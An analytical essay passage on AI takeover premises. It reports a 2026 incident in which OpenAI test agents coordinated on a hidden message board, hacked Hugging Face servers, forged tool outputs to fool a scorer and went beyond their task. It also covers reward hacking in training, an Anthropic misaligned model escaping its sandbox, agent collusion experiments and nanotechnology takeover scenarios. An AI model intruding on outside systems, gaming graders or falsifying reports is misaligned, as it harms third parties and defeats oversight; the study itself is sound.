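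OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and some noticed traces of the others there. One began leaving messages on 8 July. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

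If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board. But when the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board soon joined it.

OpenAI reports that the agents reached the public internet, found exposed credentials for 14 Hugging Face users, and used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level control of one group of machines. They also got into a computing environment rented by another company's customer and used it as an easier route to the internet.

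OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. Staff then found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another way through the next day. OpenAI did not notice the new activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

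OpenAI has since corrected and extended its early statements. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also said that its Astra model had not taken part, and that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate.

### What the agents were trying to get

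METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the program that would score them. The investigators had read the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning before they acted. Early accounts held that the agents attacked to steal answers, and OpenAI's technical report still gives that explanation.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat seem legitimate, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

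The agents spent days trying to deceive that check and broke into another company in the process, but OpenAI had never switched it on. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

This mistake is good evidence of planning, because a simple habit would not respond to a check that the agents wrongly believed was part of the test. It also fits what OpenAI's alignment research blog calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms a representation of whatever grades it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when their access had revealed little about the scorer. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest then, but the decline is only moderate evidence because many of the agents' runs also ended that day. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien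 Carreira of Hugging Face similarly said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

The agents' pursuit of their own scores explains only part of what they did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Agents recruiting on the board looked for those with little computing budget left, or told those that had already seen a calculated flag that they had nothing to lose. Agents also said they joined the attack partly to help their peers, even while recognising that it was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI's explanation is that it trains models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and that this cooperation spread to channels it had not intended.

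The agents also interfered with the evidence people would later use to understand them. METR found false tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

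### How far the test was to blame

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found they accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

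OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when the models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the attacks depended partly on the test conditions, because a strong tendency to gather access in every setting would be harder to suppress.

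But a faulty test is only part of the explanation. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, for example when a file is missing or an account has expired. An agent that reports the problem is safe even when a test is faulty. These agents instead looked for a way around their limits, and OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded this.

### What training had rewarded

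In May 2026, two months before the intrusion, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The internal research model that later led the Hugging Face attack was trained while this early message board and the route to the internet were open.

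OpenAI reviewed that model's training afterwards and found that agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour on unrelated tasks. One task asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded again. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and more often passed each other information they were not supposed to share.

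This is the clearest evidence so far for the carry-over premise. When the permitted route failed, the agents looked for access that nobody had offered them, which is a narrower behaviour than a drive to gather resources. They did this in spreadsheet work, software tasks and security tests, and finally against a company that had no part in the test. Similar surroundings helped the behaviour transfer, since the agents used the same kind of package service in training and in July, and had already searched Hugging Face for files in May. There is also some support for the spread premise, because training strengthened the behaviour for weeks even though OpenAI was trying to remove reward hacks and had caught most of those it knew about.

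The causal claim rests largely on OpenAI's review of its own records. OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run new experiments on the research model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour in such incidents, and that this work could take weeks or months.

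*Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more direct test of the causal claim. Anthropic's researchers trained a large model by reinforcement learning on many tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They regard the result as "a plausible proxy" for what might happen if a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials, and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

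Researchers chose the training conditions for this experiment in advance, so its resemblance to the Hugging Face incident supports OpenAI's account. The model broke in to find an answer key, which is evidence of score-seeking rather than of a general tendency to seek access. But it also gave advice on weapons and cyberattacks when researchers asked, which suggests that training on cheatable tasks can change behaviour well beyond the tests. The experiment does not show how common such models would be in practice, because Anthropic deliberately left in faults that developers normally try to remove.

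### Anthropic's own incidents and tests of self-copying

Days after OpenAI's first disclosure in July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency described the tests as misconfigured and dated the earliest incident to April. An agent told to attack a practice target will attack a real one if the test connects it to the wrong machine, or if it cannot tell the two apart. The incidents show what the agents could do to real systems, but faulty tests may explain much of why they did it.

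Access to a machine matters more if an agent can copy itself there. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that some AI systems built on language models could create working copies of themselves without human help. A preprint from May 2026, cited in the PNAS exchange, reports agents that copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting weaknesses in them. Both results are about ability, and an agent that can copy itself when researchers set it that task may never do so otherwise. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had days of internet access and strong hacking skills, but the large projects METR describes were all attempts to cheat the test.

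### Agents that change after release

All these agents got their tendencies from training, before release. An agent that keeps a record of its past work can also change after release, without further training. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Alignment Tipping Process* by adding each agent's earlier decisions and rewards to its prompt, so that it could learn from them while its network stayed the same.

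In an experiment by Han and colleagues, an agent solving mathematics problems lost 0.7 points if it used a software tool and 0.2 if it reasoned without one. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected score only if it raised the chance of success by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one. The agents gained experience on easy problems over five rounds, and the researchers then tested them on hard ones. They compared two models, plus two versions of the smaller one, Qwen3-4B, that they had trained to use tools, one with DPO and the other with GRPO.

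| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

A habit that helped on easy problems carried over to hard ones, where it did harm, and the extra training did not prevent this. But the agents moved towards using fewer resources, because using them lowered their scores. If these models had a general tendency to gather resources, it was too weak to overcome a small penalty. An agent that could use extra computing without penalty, and got better results from it, might learn to use more, although Han and colleagues did not test this.

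Their other main experiment shows how such a habit could spread. Eight agents each started with one unit of capital and decided in every round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. The others' capital stayed the same. Every agent then saw every other agent's choice and its result. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion became more common over the three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it.

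The behaviour spread in this game because agents learned from a shared record, much as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case. No agent made copies of itself. The scenarios were short, artificial and played by small models, so the rates can't be used to predict what commercial agents would do. An operator could also reverse the change by deleting the record, since the underlying network had not changed. In commercial use, deleting it would also erase the agent's memory of its customer's work.

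## Whether computing power could be turned into powerful technologies

The agents in these incidents gained processors, passwords and files, and they acted only on computers. Computing power cannot move physical objects by itself. For the premise about power to hold, a system would have to turn gains like these into technologies that can reshape the world on a large scale.

### From processors to factories

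A system with extra computing power would still need money, laboratories, manufacturing and energy to cause large-scale physical change, and it would need people's help to get most of them. How far it could go depends partly on whether those people know what they are helping with.

| Needed | Software alone | With people who think the work is ordinary | With people who knowingly help |
|---|---|---|---|
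| Money | Steal or mine digital money | Sell services online | Found a company, borrow from banks |
| Laboratory results | Analyse published data, run simulations | Order tests from a contract laboratory | Run a private laboratory |
| Manufacturing | Write design files | Order parts from online workshops | Build a factory |
| Energy | Use the electricity of machines it controls | Rent space in more data centres | Build a power station |

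Software can already do the things in the "alone" column, though owners may notice the theft. A contract laboratory could work for an AI without knowing it, but it can ask who the customer is, and many companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. A system with willing helpers would be limited mostly by what they could do. One that worked openly for a large company or a government could use that organisation's laboratories and factories, although the organisation might then gain the power instead of the system.

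The amount of computing power also matters. Suppose a system secretly controls 1,000 processors that rent for $2 an hour each. Renting them out for a year would bring in about $17.5 million. That would pay for a small laboratory and its staff, but a modern chip factory costs billions. Someone would also probably notice the loss of 1,000 processors long before the year ended.

### The nanotechnology scenario

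Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent system could skip most of these steps. Yudkowsky (2008) described the best-known short cut in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

1. The system learns to predict a protein's shape from its genetic sequence.
2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and post them.
3. It pays or tricks someone into mixing the proteins.
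4. The mixture assembles into a simple machine that follows instructions and builds a better machine. The process ends in molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom.

Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking for a mind running a million times faster than ours. He offered it as one possible route and expected a cleverer mind to find a better one. In Bostrom's retelling in *Superintelligence* (2014), the system prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

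The scenario rests on the view that power comes from intelligence. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) points out that humans began without impressive claws, teeth or armour and defeated stronger animals by inventing weapons. Intelligence also produced the gun, which people overlook when they say that intelligence is no match for one. This is a good reason to expect intelligence to lead to power eventually, but it is little evidence of how quickly that would happen, since people needed thousands of years of work with real materials to get from spears to guns.

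The first step has largely happened. Fortune (2022) reported that DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, almost every one known. The other steps have not happened. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing new proteins that will join up in a beaker, move as intended and respond to instructions. But no superintelligent system has tried, so the failure to reach the later steps is only weak evidence against the scenario.

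*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later version of the argument that starts from biology. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves, often in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that make proteins, can build any protein they receive instructions for. Proteins also guide the growth of materials such as bone and wood, so ribosomes might be used to make tools that handle stronger materials. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out designs for machines of this kind, which could double in number every hour.

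Algae show that self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone can make them out of diamond. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work, and nobody has built one. According to the supplement, the nanotechnology route is a guess, and the book's case does not depend on it because a superintelligent system could win without an overwhelming technological advantage.

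### How fast self-copying machines could grow

A parcel contains very little protein, so the scenario depends on machines that multiply. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) write that the physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first scientists to worry about such machines, in a 1972 lecture. Drexler made the worry famous with the term "gray goo", which means a mass of tiny machines that turns living things into copies of itself.

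Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. If nothing held the machines back, their total mass would follow:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a machine takes to copy itself. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds per copy. Living things contain enough carbon for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such machines. The formula gives about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours, for a single machine to multiply to that mass.

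Physical limits slow the process. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to reach the whole world from one place, though releasing them at a million places would cut this to 40 minutes. The designs of the time also needed more sulphur than living things contain, which could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine would release about 100 megajoules. The last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the living world, would release the most heat. Its minimum duration is:

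t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, T is the highest average surface temperature allowed, and P is the heat arriving from the Sun. The constants ε and σ determine how fast a warm surface radiates heat into space. The table gives approximate results, starting from this simplified model's baseline average of about 8 °C.

| Average surface temperature | Minimum time for the last doubling |
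|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 months |
| 27 °C | 4 months |
| 47 °C | 7 weeks |
| 100 °C | 2 weeks |

The heat from fast machines would therefore reveal them, and very fast machines would boil or burn the material they were consuming. But the warning would come late in their growth. In the 27 °C case, heat would start to limit growth when the machines had reached only 0.001% of the mass of living things. By Freitas's figures, they could reach that point in a few hours if they had spread widely enough, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

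Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would allow people to respond in time, but that holds only if they already have countermeasures. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* acknowledges that these would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

The 2025 supplement disputes some of these numbers. It argues that Freitas relied on Drexler's overcautious assumption that one radiation strike would disable a machine, and that the true minimum could be from three hours to thirty days. The heat limit still applies. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a final doubling that took thirty days would raise the average surface temperature to about 65 °C. Finishing in three hours without overheating the biosphere would require machines hundreds of times more efficient, and Freitas knew of no design for them.

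Freitas thought such machines were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because they would have to meet many demanding requirements at once. He expected them only after long, purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments in creating artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm.

Drexler later argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines. A factory could instead use many fixed devices that each do one job. These devices would depend on purified materials and an outside power supply, so they could not work in a forest. If engineers build factories this way, nobody would have an ordinary reason to build a machine that consumes living things, and an accident would be much less likely. Deliberate misuse would still be possible, whether by people or by a planner that controlled the factory.

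### The cost of trials

Evolutionary search faces a further obstacle because it learns by trial and error. Although trials run inside a computer can be quick, physical trials can go no faster than the physical processes they involve.

Suppose a search needs ten million trials. One processor could finish in under three hours if each trial takes a millisecond on a computer. If each is instead a one-day laboratory experiment, 1,000 test rigs running without a break would need about 27 years. At $100 per experiment, the search would cost $1 billion, or about 57 years of income from the 1,000 rented processors.

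The same arithmetic applies to Thompson's search for circuits, which ran 250,000 trials of about five seconds each, or roughly two weeks in all. At one trial a day, it would have taken 685 years.

Extra rigs help less than they seem to, because each round of the search builds on the last. With 1,000 rigs, the 27-year search has 10,000 rounds of 1,000 variants each. With 100,000 rigs, the same number of tests takes only 100 days but allows only 100 rounds. If a design needs 1,000 improvements and a variant gains at most one per round, 100 rounds are too few to reach it.

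### Replacing trials with thought

Defenders of the scenario reply that an intelligent system would not need so many trials. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a system could find the answer in old observations, devise a quicker test, or run many unreliable tests at once and combine the results. It could also order a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one.

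Simulation could reduce laboratory testing the most. If a simulator weeded out 99.9% of the ten million candidates, 10,000 would remain, and 1,000 rigs could test them in ten days. This works only if the simulator accurately models what determines a candidate's real performance. The evolved aircraft brake and the soft robot scored well because of errors in their simulators, and a search that keeps the best 0.1% of candidates will tend to select those that exploit such errors. Engineers can correct the simulator after each batch of experiments, but every correction requires another round in the laboratory.

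Computers cannot simulate most materials with perfect accuracy. To describe 28 interacting electrons exactly on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, a conventional computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which are often very good, but only experiments can show how good they are for an unfamiliar molecular machine.

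The other way to reduce the number of trials is for the planner to understand the problem better beforehand. Engineers can test software constantly because tests cost little, but they think much harder before launching a space probe. Thinking faster then shortens a project until most of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments. If a ten-year project involves nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes in a year and a few days. To finish sooner, it would need quicker or fewer experiments.

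The supplement's example of such ingenuity is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods, but the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years. Faster thinkers might have found those methods at the start, or they might have needed the early years' experience to find them.

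These replies help the case for planners much more than the case for blind search. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains at length why natural selection is poorly suited to engineering. Even a useful mutation can take hundreds of generations to spread. If a device needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Freely rotating wheels have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. A tiny arm for placing atoms is useless until it is complete, so selection can't build one through a series of useful steps. Rigid, strongly bonded structures are also harder to evolve than proteins, because they are much less likely to keep working after a random change.

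The best-known argument that computing power leads to nanotechnology is also an argument that evolution alone would not get there. In its strongest form, the premise about power requires selection to have produced a very capable planner first. Systems like AlphaEvolve fall between blind evolution and such a planner. A language model can propose several coordinated changes at once, which blind mutation almost never does, but the search still needs an evaluator for every candidate. This works well for chips because software can check much of a chip's design before anyone makes it, but nobody has such an evaluator for molecular factories.

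### Evolving physical objects

Researchers have considered moving the whole evolutionary process out of the computer. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, both the search and its products are digital. In the second, the search is digital and people then build the winning design, such as an antenna. In the third, physical objects reproduce, vary and die. The paper's suggested uses range from robots that adapt to another planet to bacteria that clean up oil.

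The main obstacle is reproduction. Robots can assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules, but Eiben and colleagues reported that no machine could copy the motors, gears and microelectronics inside the modules. Such a robot population can grow only while factories supply parts, so people can stop its growth by stopping deliveries, much as they can stop self-copying software by switching off the machines it runs on.

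Bacteria already reproduce, so engineers only have to supply the variation and the selection. Eiben and colleagues therefore thought this field was perhaps the closest to a breakthrough. It also lacks the safeguard that robots have, because bacteria find their own materials. They warn of "runaway evolution", meaning uncontrolled population growth, possibly with new and unwanted traits. They recommend a kill switch, such as a gene that makes cells destroy themselves, but warn that bacteria may evolve to escape it. If the gene breaks in one cell, that cell survives when the others die, as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics.

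They also point out that evolution is slow. Designers could wait months for robots to adapt to Mars, but medical robots in a patient's body would have only hours. If an AI system tried to gain power by evolving physical machines, people would also have more time to notice.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Software has advanced further at gaining access to other computers than at any other step from processors to factories, and agents have already broken into real companies. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulated networks may be easier to attack than well-defended real ones,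 but the result suggests that it is becoming easier for software with some computing power to gain more.

There is less evidence on laboratory work, and it suggests that this step is harder. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which beginners attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. The models did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the whole series. Correct instructions do not give a beginner manual skill or the experience to see why a culture has died. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later systems are more capable. A system that hired trained technicians would also not depend on beginners.

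Automated laboratories could reduce the need for human labour. By April 2024, the National Academies' workshop briefing material, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), included papers on chemical research run by language models and on an AI-driven robotic chemist. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. This suits evolutionary search. But the robots can only do what their equipment allows, and people still order the chemicals, clear blockages and repair the machines. An agent that broke into such a laboratory's systems could run experiments until the supplies ran out or the staff noticed. As companies connect more laboratories and workshops to the internet, software will be able to do more of these steps without anyone knowingly helping.

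Nobody has worked out how far computing power would take a system towards a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult it would be to develop nanotechnology or other powerful technologies. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use, then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Such work can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, and a rocket first got there 41 years later. Epoch AI admits, however, that it chose examples that had succeeded.

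Damon Binder estimates that a minimal solar power system he designed could double in size within weeks, the only public estimate of its kind that Epoch AI knows of. If he is right, energy might not hold back a highly automated economy for long. But his estimate assumes plenty of robot labour, which an AI system with only computing power would still have to obtain.
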